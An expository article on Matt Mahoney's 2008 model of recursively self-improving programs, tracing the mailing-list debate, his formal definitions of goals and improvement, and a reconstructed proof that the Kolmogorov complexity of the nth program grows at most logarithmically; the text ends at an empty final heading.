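# Mahoney's model of self-improving programs and its logarithmic bound

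## The question behind the model and the ideas it needs

Matt Mahoney's paper *A Model for Recursively Self Improving Programs*, first drafted in September 2008, concerns a computer program that writes a better program, which writes a better one, and so on for ever. No information comes in from outside once the first program is fixed. Mahoney concluded that the information content of the nth program grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of n. This growth is very slow, since the base-2 logarithm of a million is about twenty.

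The process is called recursive self-improvement, and the idea is nearly as old as the computer. The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2015) collects the early statements in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. I. J. Good argued in the 1960s that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow. John von Neumann thought that automata above some critical size could build things more complex than themselves, while smaller ones could build only simpler things. Alan Turing made a more modest proposal in 1950, which was to write a program that resembles a child's mind and then educate it. Good's machine, at least on the usual reading, would not need a teacher as Turing's would, and Mahoney wanted to know whether anybody could show such a machine working,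 even on a small scale.

### The question of June 2008

On 15 June 2008 Mahoney, known for his work on data compression, posted *Is there a model for RSI?* (Mahoney, 2008) to SL4, a mailing list about the technological singularity, the supposed point at which machine intelligence rapidly outpaces ours. He asked for a simulated environment in which agents make themselves more intelligent by some reasonable measure. He ruled out genetic algorithms, where agents change at random and survive according to a fitness function they did not choose, and simulations that give the agents advice on how to improve. In a follow-up five days later, he specified that the parent must have sole authority to judge its children's fitness.

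His message listed arguments on both sides. One in favour was that people improve themselves by going to school, practising and reading, though he added that this is arguably not recursive self-improvement. Another was that Moore's law suggested there would be computers with the power of a human brain within a few decades, or sooner with better algorithms, and that making a machine more intelligent should only require upgrading its hardware. He also estimated that evolution used only about 10^7 bits of genetic information to produce a brain that can learn 10^9 bits, which it stores in some 10^15 synapses. A brain can therefore hold a hundred times the information in its own blueprint, so our cognitive capacity doesn't stop us from understanding our own code.

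That argument is weaker than it looks. The raw human genome is about 6 × 10^9 bits at two bits per base pair, so the figure of 10^7 presumably covers only the part that matters for building a brain, and Mahoney gave no derivation of it. Having room to store a blueprint is also not the same as understanding it. Finally, the 10^9 bits reach the brain through the senses. If the numbers are right, a brain built from 10^7 bits takes in a hundred times that much information from its surroundings, which is the kind of help Mahoney had excluded.

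Against self-improvement he offered these four points:

- A Turing machine, the standard mathematical idealisation of a computer, cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity.
- An agent that could reliably produce or test a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent.
- Nobody knows how to test for an IQ above 200.
- As far as he knew, there was no non-evolutionary model of the process in humans, animals, machines or software.

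The point about algorithmic complexity became the logarithmic bound after some corrections. The claim that a parent must already be as capable as its child has met more criticism. In his essay *Complexity and Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky treats the idea that a parent needs this capability to build its child as sophistry, like inferring from Einstein's achievements that his mother must have been a great physicist. The idea that a parent needs it to test its child is harder to dismiss, and Mahoney spent most of his follow-up on it.

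Some problems are hard to solve but easy to check, such as factoring the product of two 1,000-digit primes, or finding members of a list of integers that add up to zero (the subset-sum problem). A parent program might use such problems to recognise a child cleverer than itself. Mahoney imagined an agent that makes a randomly altered copy of itself and plays chess against it, and the loser dies. Because the alteration is random, the copy might break the rules, for example by killing its opponent after losing its queen. Even if all the players were honest, later generations might solve chess completely, and improvement would then stop.

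Factoring can be made harder without limit by using larger numbers, but Mahoney saw a deeper problem, which is that nobody has proved that any of these problems is hard. We believe they are hard because many people have tried and failed, so a solver has shown only that it is slightly better than those people. Even a proof that the general problem is hard would not be enough, because some cases would still be easy. For example, it is obvious that no subset of {1, 2, ..., n} adds up to zero, and that the subset {−1, 1} of {−1, 1, 2, ..., n} does. Mahoney thought that picking out the hard cases takes as much intelligence as solving them. He also considered having parent and child compete by inventing puzzles for each other, but suspected that this would fail too, because the average child would be less intelligent than its parent and the test would not be accurate enough to make up the difference.

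By September Mahoney had put the question to three mailing lists, and as far as he knew the answer was still no. In a reply on one of them, a list about artificial general intelligence, he named two systems outside the agent that do test intelligence beyond a single human brain (Mahoney, 2008): the economy, where success is measured in dollars, and evolution, where it is measured in descendants. He cared about the question because, if recursive self-improvement is possible, the builders of the first self-improving AI have to give it goals that are friendly to people and stay stable through every rewrite, which is very hard. If it is impossible, he thought, intelligence will develop by evolution alone and nobody will choose its goals.

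### The draft and its later history

On 14 September 2008 Mahoney told the SL4 list that he had written a "(rather trivial)" recursively self-improving program and a draft paper that tried to define the idea rigorously. *A model of RSI*, a reply by list member Denis (2008), preserves the announcement and a message Mahoney sent two days after it. In that message, Mahoney discussed which examples he would call self-improvement. Books on how to write books might qualify, as might computer-aided design of faster computers and genetic engineering of humans for larger brains. He excluded machine learning, evolution, economic development and human education, although in June human education had still been among the arguments in favour, with a caveat. His criterion was that recursive self-improvement uses no external information that was not available at the start.

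*Artificial Superintelligence* (Reddy, 2020), an unrefereed preprint that cites Mahoney's paper, makes the same distinction and gives an example of a program that might qualify. The program's goal is to find large prime numbers within a limited number of steps. It varies its own source code and tests whether the changed versions find larger primes.

Mahoney's paper is usually dated 2010. *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, a 2015 conference paper by Yampolskiy, gives that year in its reference list. It sets out Mahoney's definitions and states his result without reproducing the proof. The reference lists Mahoney's own website and no journal or proceedings, and there is no sign that the paper was peer reviewed. This matters less for a short mathematical argument than for an experiment, because readers can check the steps. But it probably means that no referee questioned whether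 Mahoney's definitions capture what people mean by self-improvement.

### Universal machines, and programs as numbers

A Turing machine has a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape, on which it reads and writes symbols one at a time. Each machine does one job, fixed by its table. Turing showed in 1936 that some of these machines are universal, meaning they can reproduce the behaviour of any other Turing machine step by step, given a description of that machine and its input. We now call such a description a program. An ordinary laptop would be a universal machine if its memory never ran out. Mahoney fixes one universal machine, calls it L, and runs every program in his sequence on it.

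A program is a string of bits, and any such string, whatever its length, can be read as a whole number. One way is to put a 1 in front of the string, so that leading zeros are not lost, and read the result in binary. For example, the text "Hi" is 0100100001101001 in the usual character code, and with the extra 1 in front it becomes the number 84,073.

When programs are represented as numbers, a program that outputs a number may also be outputting another program, and that is all "writing a successor" has to mean. A rule that assigns a score to every number also scores whatever any program outputs. Mahoney's formal definition of a goal is a rule of this kind.

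### Kolmogorov complexity

"Information content" in Mahoney's result means Kolmogorov complexity, which his June message calls "algorithmic complexity". The primer *The Complexity of Things* (2012) motivates it with two strings of 50 binary digits, one that just repeats 10 and one with no visible pattern. The second clearly looks more random, but fifty tosses of a fair coin produce each string with the same probability, 2^−50, so probability theory can't be used to rank individual outcomes by randomness. Kolmogorov complexity allows such a ranking by assigning each string a complexity K, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it given no input.

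The contrast is starker for strings of a million bits. The Python instruction print("10"*500000) produces the string in which 10 is repeated half a million times. The instruction has 18 characters, or 144 bits at eight bits per character, so the string's K (with Python as the language) is at most 144.

For a string of a million coin tosses, K is never much more than a million, because a program can always quote the string in full and print it. K is also almost never much less. There are 2^1,000,000 strings of this length but fewer than 2^999,990 programs shorter than 999,990 bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in a thousand has a description that saves more than ten bits. High K therefore means only that a string is hard to describe, and pure noise has about the highest K possible for its length.

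The definition depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. The article *Kolmogorov complexity* gives the standard argument. You can turn the shortest program for a string in language B into a program in language A by writing an interpreter for B in A and attaching the B program to it. The new program is longer by the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every string. So K measured in A exceeds K measured in B by at most a fixed number of bits, and the same reasoning works in the other direction. Ray Solomonoff published the underlying theorem in 1960, five years before the paper by Andrei Kolmogorov, after whom the measure is named.

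The constant can be large. An interpreter of 100 kilobytes is 800,000 bits, nearly as long as the million-bit strings above, so a statement such as "this program has a K of exactly 5,000" means little unless one names the language. The choice of language does not affect statements about growth, such as Mahoney's result, because a fixed number of bits does not change how fast a quantity rises as n increases.

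No program can compute K. Suppose a program of 100,000 bits returned K for any string. We could add a few lines that go through all strings in order of length and print the first one whose K is greater than a million. The whole program would still be far shorter than a million bits, but it would print a string that, by the definition of K, no program of a million bits or fewer can print. So the supposed program cannot exist. A longer program would fail in the same way, because we could raise the threshold well above its length, and each doubling of the threshold adds only about one bit to the program.

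Any program that prints the string gives an upper limit on K, because K is no greater than that program's length. The difficulty is showing that no shorter program prints the string. One could run all the shorter programs and check their output, but some will run forever, and no general method can tell those from the ones that are merely slow. Mahoney's bound avoids this difficulty because it is an upper limit, so one can prove it by exhibiting a suitable program.

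### What logarithmic growth means

A machine can output one of greater algorithmic complexity, contrary to the literal claim in Mahoney's June message. On 22 June Peter de Blanc described on the list a machine that copies itself but gives the copy a model number one higher than its own. The descendants are all different, so there are infinitely many, but only finitely many machines are no more complex than the first. Some descendant must therefore be more complex than the first machine, and the parent of the earliest such descendant has output a machine more complex than itself.

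Two days later McCabe (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, conceded the point and gave the correct theorem, which states that the complexity of an output is at most the complexity of the function that computes it, plus the complexity of the input, plus a small constant. So complexity can rise from parent to child. De Blanc's machine also shows that such a rise may amount to little, since only a serial number changes from one generation to the next.

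Yudkowsky's essay claims that a closed system without true randomness can never increase in Kolmogorov complexity, which seems to conflict with this. His own example reconciles the two. The laws of physics might take 500 bits to write down, and a program of that size would generate the entire universe, but a description of the Earth alone would take far more because it must also specify where in the universe the Earth is. Similarly, a program that generates the endless line of successors need be hardly longer than the seed program that starts the line. Singling out the nth successor also requires specifying n, which is the source of the logarithm in Mahoney's bound.

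The base-2 logarithm of n, written log2 n, is the number of times one must double 1 to reach n. It differs from the number of binary digits in n by at most one.

| n | log2 n |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 29.9 |
| 10^12 | 39.9 |
| 10^80 | 265.8 |

Multiplying n by a thousand adds about ten to its logarithm. In the last row, n is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, and its logarithm is still smaller than the number of bits in a short sentence.

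Mahoney's result is that K(Pn) = O(log n), where Pn is the nth program in the sequence. This means that there are constants a and b, the same for every n greater than 1, such that K(Pn) ≤ a·log2 n + b. The constant b includes the size of the seed program and may be enormous. The formula limits only how much complexity later programs can add to the seed's.

The logarithmic bound is an upper limit, so a successor's actual complexity may be well below it, or even lower than an earlier successor's. For successor number 2^1000, the base-2 logarithm is 1,000, but "2^1000" is a very short description of that number, so this successor can be simpler than many that come before it.

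## What counts as a goal, an improvement and a self-improving program

Mahoney's bound applies to a sequence of programs in which each is better than the last, so he needed a definition of "better" that works for any program. He started with a rule for scoring numbers and built up to a program that writes an endless sequence of improved successors. The definitions below follow Yampolskiy's 2015 restatement. Unattributed examples are not Mahoney's.

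### Goals and time limits

A goal is a function G: N → R that gives every natural number a real-valued score. Every output has a code number, so G scores every possible output, including nonsense. For the goal of finding large primes, G(n) could be n when n is prime and 0 otherwise. The simplest choice is the identity, G(n) = n, under which a larger output is always better.

P(t) is the number that program P outputs when it receives t as input and runs for t steps on the universal machine L. If P has not halted by then, P(t) is 0. The output of a program that halts is treated as a positive number, so 0 always means that P did not halt in time.

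The number t is therefore both the input and the deadline. A program that searches for primes can test one number after another, store the largest prime found so far, and print it shortly before step t. Without t as input, it could not determine when to stop, and a program that is still searching at step t scores no better than one that has done nothing.

P has goal G at time t if two conditions hold:

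- There is some t′ > t with G(P(t′)) > G(P(t)), so some longer time limit gives a better score.
- For all t′ > t, G(P(t′)) ≥ G(P(t)), so no longer time limit gives a worse one.

Suppose a program's scores, starting at t = 1, are 3, 5, 4, 6, 7, 8, and keep rising. It has the goal at t = 1, because every later score is above 3. It does not have the goal at t = 2, because the score drops from 5 to 4 at t = 3. It has the goal from t = 3 onwards.

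Yampolskiy then writes of a program having goal G, with no time attached, and adds that its score increases with t and has no maximum "for t > C". He does not define C, but the natural reading is that P has goal G if it has the goal at every time after some point C. The score may stay level for long stretches, for example while a program searches for the next prime, as long as it always rises again.

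Under this definition, a program has a goal if its output keeps improving as it gets more time, regardless of how it works internally. Most programs that have one goal have many. For example, a program that outputs t has the goals G(n) = n, G(n) = n² and G(n) = the number of digits in n.

Mahoney knew that a trivial program can easily satisfy such a definition. In September 2008, Rene de Visser proposed a measure of efficiency on the artificial general intelligence mailing list: output minus resource use, divided by resource use. Mahoney replied with a one-line program that prints the word "paperclip" forever. It produces a lot of text with few resources, so it is intelligent by de Visser's measure. A version that prints "paperclip" as often as t steps allow, and then halts, has the identity goal under Mahoney's own definition, because longer texts have larger code numbers. The fault is in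 the choice of G, since the definitions work for any G and it is up to the user to pick one that gives high scores to useful output.

### When one program improves on another

For Q to improve on P with respect to G, both programs must have goal G, and Q must do better. Mahoney's exact condition for doing better is uncertain because the symbols for "there exists" and "for all" are missing from the electronic text of both of Yampolskiy's papers. The first half of the remaining text is the inequality G(Q(t)) > G(P(t)), for an unspecified t. The second half contains a negation sign, the variables t and t′ > t, and the same inequality.

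This definition cannot be right as written. Its second half seems to contradict its first, and t′ is missing from the inequality it is supposed to govern. The passage also requires P and Q to "have goal Q", which must be a slip for G. The most likely fix is to swap the two programs in the second inequality, so that the second half rules out the old program being ahead at time t′.

The first half must then mean "for some t" rather than "for every t", because under a very short time limit neither program halts, both outputs are 0 and the scores tie. The second half has four possible readings, depending on which quantifiers go before the inequality G(P(t′)) > G(Q(t′)).

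| Second condition | In words | Can two programs each improve on the other? |
|---|---|---|
| not (for all t, for all t′ > t) | The old program is not ahead at every time | Yes |
| not (for some t, for all t′ > t) | The old program never takes a permanent lead | Yes |
| not (for all t, for some t′ > t) | From some time on, the old program is never ahead | Yes |
| not (for some t, for some t′ > t) | The old program is never ahead at all | No |

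The last column matters because a definition of improvement should not allow two programs to improve on each other. For example, under the identity goal, one program could output the largest even number up to t and another the largest odd number up to t. At t = 10 they output 10 and 9, at t = 11 they output 10 and 11, and they keep alternating this way, so neither takes a permanent lead. If improvement only requires that the old program never takes a permanent lead (the weak reading), each program improves on the other. An endless alternation between them would then count as an improving sequence, even though it only repeats the same two programs.

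Requiring that, from some time on, the old program is never ahead excludes the even and odd pair but still allows other cycles. Suppose one program outputs t at every time t except t = 10, when it outputs 9, and another outputs t except at t = 20, when it outputs 19. Each beats the other exactly once and they tie at all times after t = 20, so each improves on the other.

Only the strictest condition, that the old program is never ahead, rules out such cycles. But it is too strict, because it can reject a better program for taking slightly longer to produce its first answer, as better programs often do. Suppose P needs 50 steps to produce its first answer and Q needs 51. At t = 50 P is ahead, because Q's output still counts as 0, so Q does not improve on P however good its later answers are.

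A simple condition that avoids both problems is that there is some t such that for all t′ > t, G(Q(t′)) > G(P(t′)). This means that from some point on, Q stays ahead of P. Two programs can't both meet this condition relative to each other, and a successor can still meet it after a slow start. Deleting the negation sign from the second half of Yampolskiy's text, while leaving the programs in their printed order, gives roughly the same condition. The negation sign appears in both of his papers, but it may well have been carried over from one to the other, since they share most of their wording.

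From here on, "improves" means a lasting lead. The logarithmic bound does not depend on this choice, because it relies only on each program outputting the next. The choice does affect which programs count as self-improving. Under the weak reading, they include two programs that output each other for ever, although their information content never rises above a fixed level.

The definition doesn't limit how late a lead can begin, so even a lasting lead can be worthless in practice. It may begin at t = 10^100, more steps than any computer will ever run, and the successor may do worse at every shorter time limit.

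Using a single score raises a further difficulty. Yampolskiy argues that no change is strictly an improvement, because it always trades gains in some areas for losses in others, and he asks how to compare a program that is better at chess with one that is better at poker. Mahoney's definitions settle any such comparison once G is fixed, because G assigns every output a single number. But they include no rule for how G should weigh chess against poker.

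### The self-improving program

An improving sequence with respect to G is an infinite sequence of programs P1, P2, P3, ... in which Pi+1 improves on Pi for every i > 0. This definition doesn't require any program to produce the next, so a person could have written each one separately. Mahoney connected them by allowing −1 as an input. A program given −1 outputs another program, coded as a number, instead of working on its goal as it does when given an ordinary t.

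A seed program P1 is recursively self-improving for the goal G exactly when every program in the sequence outputs the next one on input −1, so that Pi(−1) = Pi+1, and the sequence is an improving sequence for G.

Minus one cannot be a number of steps, so the program presumably runs on this input until it halts. The time limit therefore applies to work on the goal, not to writing successors. A program could spend a trillion steps designing its successor without affecting its score.

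It is easy to write a program that meets the definition. The following one, in Python, does so with the identity as its goal:

```
i = 1
s = 'i = %d\ns = %r\nt = int(input())\nprint(s %% (i+1, s) if t == -1 else i*t)'
t = int(input())
print(s % (i+1, s) if t == -1 else i*t)
```

The first line holds a serial number, i. The second holds a template of the whole program, with gaps for the serial number and the template itself. The last two lines read the input, t, and act on it. The program prints i times t for an ordinary t. If t is −1, it fills in the gaps and prints the result, which is the same four lines with i = 2 at the top. The program is like a quine, a program that prints its own text, except that it adds 1 to i as it prints.

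The four lines are a recursively self-improving program in Mahoney's sense. At t = 1,000 the first three programs in the sequence score 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000. Each program's score grows without limit as t grows, so each has the identity goal. A later program may need a few more steps to multiply, but the number of steps depends on the number of digits in t and i, so both parent and successor finish in time when t is large enough. From then on the successor always scores higher, because (i + 1) × t is greater than i × t. On input −1 each program prints the next one.

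This program is closely related to Peter de Blanc's self-copying machine, whose model number has no effect on what the machine does. In this program the model number multiplies the output, which is enough to make every copy an improvement under the identity goal.

The program Mahoney announced in September may have been similar. He called it "rather trivial", and neither of Yampolskiy's papers reproduces it. Reddy's preprint may contain a trace of it. Reddy defines an improving sequence in almost the same words as Yampolskiy, but adds that G is "the identity goal". If Reddy took this from Mahoney, Mahoney's example also needed only to print larger and larger numbers.

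Nobody would call the Python program intelligent. With i = 1000000000 in its first line, it would have started at the billionth program. A short program that prints t × t and never changes eventually overtakes every program in the infinite sequence of self-improving programs, because it passes Pi soon after t exceeds i.

The Python program also never gets better at improving itself, which most people would expect from the word "recursive". The millionth program writes its successor in exactly the same way as the first. Yampolskiy's description of recursive self-improvement requires a system that "gets better at getting better", with each version a better designer than the one before. Wang (2018), in *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*, similarly defines it so that each program in the sequence must have a greater ability to create future programs. Under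 Mahoney's definitions, a program's score depends only on its outputs for ordinary inputs, so its skill at writing programs counts only if G happens to reward it.

### Solved games and vanishing gains

In June, Mahoney had worried that agents competing at chess might one day solve the game and then be unable to improve. Under his definitions, no program has the goal of playing chess well, so an improving sequence for chess cannot start. Chess has finitely many positions and therefore finitely many complete strategies, so a G that scores strategies takes only finitely many values. A score that never falls and has only finitely many possible values must eventually stop rising, but a program has a goal only if its score always rises again.

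The same is true of checkers, which Yampolskiy cites as a completely solved game. By Mahoney's definition, a perfect checkers program does not have the goal of playing checkers well, because extra time does not help it. Nor does a program have a goal if its task is to prove one particular theorem or sort one particular list. People would ordinarily call these tasks goals, and a program might improve at one several times before finishing it. Mahoney's definitions cover only goals with no end, such as factoring ever larger numbers.

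A goal can allow endless improvement and still leave almost nothing to gain. Suppose the goal for the same Python program is G(n) = 1 − 1/n for positive n, with G(0) = −1. At t = 1,000, the seed program scores 0.999 and its first successor scores 0.9995. The score rises with each successor and never reaches 1, so all the conditions hold. Yet at this time limit, no successor beats the seed program by as much as 0.001.

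If we choose G(n) = 2^n, the same programs with the same outputs appear to make enormous gains. At t = 1,000 the first successor multiplies the score by 2^1000, a number with 302 digits. The definitions treat all these goals alike because they depend only on which of two scores is larger, not on the size of the difference. Any change to G that keeps the scores in the same order therefore leaves every improving sequence still improving.

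The definitions therefore do not distinguish a large improvement from a small one, or an accelerating sequence of improvements from a slowing one. Good's intelligence explosion is a claim about the rate of improvement. To analyze that rate, Mahoney used the information content of the programs instead of the goal score.

### Who tests the successors?

In June Mahoney required that the parent have sole authority over decisions about its children's fitness. In a September message that Denis quotes, he was more specific, saying that the agents carrying out the improvement must know what the goal is, how to compute it, and how to test whether they or their offspring are getting closer to it. The definitions include none of these requirements. G need not be computable, and no program in the sequence has to run a test. The Python program prints its successor without checking anything, and its successors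 are better because its author could prove in advance that they would be.

It makes sense not to require a complete test, because no program can decide, for every P and Q, whether Q improves on P. To see why, let P output t and let M be any program. Let Q simulate M for a small part of its t steps, a part that grows with t, and then output 2t if M is still running and nothing otherwise. If M never halts, Q has a lasting lead over P. If M halts, Q scores 0 for all large t and does not improve on P. A reliable test for improvement would therefore decide whether any given program halts, which Turing proved no program can do.

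Yampolskiy makes a related point with Rice's theorem, which states that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour, such as being very intelligent. He uses it to argue against systems that search blindly through all possible programs, and notes that a program designed for a specific purpose can avoid the problem. The Python example is such a program. To satisfy Mahoney's informal requirement, a self-improver would similarly have to make only changes whose effect it can establish, or accept tests that are sometimes wrong.

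Because the definitions don't require testing, they also allow a kind of self-improvement that Mahoney had explicitly rejected. On the SL4 list, Stuart Armstrong had offered a model he called crude and simplistic. Mahoney replied that artificially crippled agents that improve themselves are not an example of recursive self-improvement unless they can tell whether their offspring are free of the limitation. He added that such agents can never exceed the level of the original, uncrippled agent.

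A sequence of deliberately weakened programs can easily satisfy the formal definitions. Under the identity goal, let P1 output half of t, P2 two thirds of t, P3 three quarters of t, and so on, rounding down to a whole number. Each program has a lasting lead over its predecessor and can print the next one by the same template method as before. The improvement never ends, but every program in the sequence does worse than one that simply prints t.

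### Code, data and Mahoney's concession

The day after Mahoney announced his draft, Denis raised the more basic objection that there is no real difference between a program and its data. A universal machine starts with a program on its tape, and as it runs it can write on empty cells or overwrite the cells that hold the program. Denis argued that overwriting C cells of the program only gives the machine C more cells to use, a constant that becomes negligible as the computation grows. He accepted that a program might search for better behaviour without outside data, but he rejected as "only an illusion" the idea that rewriting itself gives a program any special power.

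His example was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which one moves a pile of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The standard program is recursive. To move three discs from peg A to peg C, it moves the top two to B, moves the largest to C, and then moves the two from B to C. It breaks down each two-disc move in the same way. As the program runs, the computer keeps a list of the moves still to do, called the stack. The list starts as a single instruction, "move three discs from A to C". The computer replaces this with more detailed instructions and deletes those it has carried out.

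A program a few lines long makes all the changes to the stack, and it stays the same throughout. Someone who watched only the stack would see a changing list of instructions and might conclude that a program was rewriting itself. Denis commented that such an observer is watching the wrong program.

The LessWrong discussion *is there a recursive self improvement hierarchy* describes a practical counterpart. Programmers have often written designs for artificial general intelligence in LISP or Prolog, languages in which another program can interpret the instructions as it runs. Such systems typically store their goals and some of their algorithms in data structures. They could change how they pursue their goals by editing this data, so it is unclear whether they would ever have to rewrite code to improve themselves.

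On 16 September Mahoney agreed with Denis that code and data cannot be told apart. He wrote that under the definitions in his paper, there is no difference between a program that rewrites itself and "a simple program with a goal", meaning one whose output would become more useful with more time. He asked how to define recursive self-improvement in a meaningful way and how to express it formally as a property of Turing machines.

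To see why he conceded, take any self-improving seed P1 whose goal is the identity. We can write a fixed program, S, that contains a copy of P1 and never changes. On input t it does the following:

1. It goes through all pairs (i, s) of positive whole numbers in a fixed order: (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1), (1, 3), (2, 2), (3, 1), and so on.
2. For each pair it runs Pi on input s for at most s steps. When it needs a program that it does not have yet, it runs the previous one on input −1.
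3. It remembers the best output so far, and prints it shortly before step t.

With more time S gets further down the same list, so its best output never gets worse. P1 alone produces outputs of unlimited size, so the best output always eventually increases, and S therefore has the identity goal. S also reaches every pair eventually, so it matches any score that any program in the sequence achieves. An outsider who saw only these results could not tell whether a program had rewritten itself a million times or a fixed program had worked for longer. The same construction works for other goals with no upper limit on the score, provided that S can compute G, which Mahoney's message already required of self-improving agents.

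P2, P3 and later programs exist only as data on the tape of S, much like the list of moves in the Tower of Hanoi. One can describe S as improving itself or as just running a long computation.

But S is slow, and at any given time limit it does worse than P1. In the Python example, the thousandth program scores a million at t = 1,000, assuming it finishes its multiplication in time. S first reaches that score at the pair (1000, 1000), number 1,998,001 on its list, so it needs at least about two million steps and probably far more. Mahoney's "no difference" is therefore correct only when there is no deadline.

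Yudkowsky makes a similar point in *Complexity and Intelligence* about a strand of RNA that copies itself in a tidal pool. A planetary ecology may in some sense be implicit in that strand, but the ecology can do far more in a given period. The thousandth program is likewise implicit in the seed, but someone with limited time would still prefer the thousandth program. Mahoney's notation could have captured this difference, since P(t) includes a time limit. Denis's argument omits it because the argument covers only the limit of unbounded computation.

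How far the fixed program lags behind depends on the sequence. In the Python example, the program that prints t × t is also fixed, and it eventually beats every member of the sequence. We can take this shortcut because we understand the sequence completely. A sequence whose programs make real discoveries may have no such shortcut, and the fixed program may then have to repeat all the work of the earlier generations each time it runs.

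In October, Denis answered Mahoney's question by proposing three steps for solving a problem: find the shortest program that defines it, find a program that computes the same function within the available resources, and run that second program. Self-improvement would mean finding ways to carry out these steps with less time and memory. This defines improvement as greater efficiency, which does distinguish a self-improver from a slow simulation of it. However, Denis recognised that the first step is uncomputable in general, and he thought that applying the method to itself was beyond any computer. He therefore suggested narrowing the problem to a particular context, such as problems that occur in reality, which he believed are far fewer than the mathematically possible ones. He did not give a formal definition.

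Mahoney's paper is usually dated 2010, two years after his concession, but nothing in the definitions that Yampolskiy reports from it answers Denis. The closest is the input −1, which, read literally, does separate self-improving programs from other programs with a goal, because S does not have to output a successor when it receives −1. Mahoney may have added this input after the exchange, or it may have been in the draft all along and he may have thought it made no real difference. Either way, the separation is weak, because the crippled sequence shows that one can turn a program as simple as "print t" into a self-improving seed by adding a handicap and a line that prints a slightly less handicapped copy.

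No condition on outputs alone could do much better, because a universal machine can reproduce the outputs of any computable process, so a fixed program can always produce the same outputs as one that rewrites itself. To exclude such fixed programs, a definition has to refer to something else, such as how long the program takes or how it is built. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses how the program is built. It describes a sequence S0, S1, S2, ... in which each program improves on its predecessor as measured by a given utility function, much as in Mahoney's model, and it requires the first program to have a specific architecture for examining itself. The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that no system in its formal model can keep modifying itself recursively without this architecture, and it compares the supposed threshold to von Neumann's critical size for automata.

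## How the logarithmic bound is derived

Anyone who has the seed program and knows n can produce the nth program with no further information. They run the seed on input −1, run the program it outputs on −1, and so on, for n − 1 runs in total.

Yampolskiy leaves out Mahoney's proof, but standard facts about Kolmogorov complexity are enough to reconstruct one. Mahoney's own version may differ in its details.

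### The proof

Take any self-improving seed P1 and any n. The following program, D, outputs Pn:

```
p = seed
repeat n - 1 times:
    p = output of p on input -1
print p
```

At the start, p is P1. After one pass through the loop, p is P1(−1), which is P2 by definition. After two passes it is P3, and after n − 1 passes it is Pn.

To find the length of D, replace the word "seed" with the shortest program that outputs P1, which has K(P1) bits, and replace n with the shortest program that outputs n, which has K(n) bits. The rest of D, including whatever it needs to run one program inside another, takes a number of bits c that depends on neither the seed nor n. So D has K(P1) + K(n) + c bits. K(Pn) is the length of the shortest program that outputs Pn, and D is one program that does so. Therefore

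K(Pn) ≤ K(P1) + K(n) + c.

The parts of D lie one after another on the tape, so the machine must be able to tell where each part ends. The usual solution is a language in which no program is the beginning of another, so that the machine recognises the end of a program on reaching it. K measured in such a language has the name "prefix complexity", and it is the version that Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, uses. For any whole number n above 1 he gives the limit

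K(n) ≤ log2 n + 2 log2 log2 n + a constant.

The term with the double logarithm comes from the extra bits that mark where n ends. In binary, a million is 11110100001001000000, which has 20 digits. Nothing in these digits shows a machine reading them off a tape where to stop, so we put the number 20, which is 10100 in binary, in front. The machine also needs the length of 10100, which is five digits, so we put five 1s and a 0 in front of that. The full code is 111110 10100 11110100001001000000, or 31 bits. The machine counts the 1s up to the first 0, reads the next five digits as the length, and then reads 20 more digits. In general, n takes about log2 n bits, its length takes about log2 log2 n bits, and the row of 1s takes about another log2 log2 n bits.

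Putting the two inequalities together gives

K(Pn) ≤ K(P1) + log2 n + 2 log2 log2 n + C,

where C combines the constants. Since log2 log2 n is never larger than log2 n, the right-hand side is at most 3 log2 n + K(P1) + C. That has the form a·log2 n + b, which is what O(log n) requires. The factor 3 is generous. Any a above 1 will do if b is large enough, because the double logarithm soon becomes negligible beside the single one.

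| n | log2 n + 2 log2 log2 n | Bits in the code described above |
|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 28.6 | 31 |
| 10^12 | 50.5 | 53 |
| 10^80 | 281.9 | 285 |

The middle column shows how many more bits than the seed the bound allows Pn, leaving out C. C may well be larger than any value in the table, since it includes the code for running one program inside another, but it is the same for every n.

The double logarithm depends on a convention about whether the machine can detect where its whole input ends. In *Kolmogorov complexity* it can, so n can go last without an end marker. This convention also makes the proof shorter. Once the seed is fixed, a computable function turns n into Pn, so the digits of n describe Pn in a language built around that function. Translating this description into the standard language adds a constant, so K(Pn) is at most log2 n plus a constant that includes the seed.

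### Which assumptions the proof needs

Nearly all the assumptions are in the line inside the loop, which requires each program to give the same output every time it runs on −1. If every program instead tossed a coin 100 times while designing its successor, and the design depended on the results, running the seed again would produce a different line of programs. To reproduce the original Pn, D would need a record of all the tosses, which comes to 100(n − 1) bits, so the bound would grow in proportion to n.

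Outside input has the same effect as coin tosses. If P5 reads a file before it writes P6, D needs a copy of the file, and K(P6) can exceed the bound by as much information as the file contains.

The loop also requires every program to halt on −1. If P5 ran forever on that input, D would never finish its fifth pass and would print nothing. Mahoney's definition guarantees halting because it requires Pi(−1) = Pi+1 for every i. No general method could verify this condition, but D doesn't have to verify it as long as it holds.

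D may need far longer than the age of the universe to finish, but K does not depend on running time. The choice of K matters because *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) shows that a cryptographic pseudorandom number generator, which is a short deterministic program, can greatly increase a measure of information that does limit running time.

The proof doesn't use the goal function, so it would also work for a sequence in which every program is worse than the last, or for things other than programs. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2016) gives the same bound for any system with a fixed starting state and a computable rule for its state at each time t. The complexity of the state at time t is at most the complexity of the rule, plus that of the starting state, plus K(t), plus a constant. This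 is because a program that contains descriptions of the rule, the starting state and t can compute the state. The bound applies, for example, to a simulated ecosystem and to a chess program that plays against itself with no random moves.

In Mahoney's sequence, the state is the current program, and the rule is to run it on −1. This rule is the same for all seeds, so its complexity adds only a constant. Any special skill at designing successors must be in the seed, and so already included in K(P1), or in programs that follow from it.

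### Why adding up single steps gives a weaker bound

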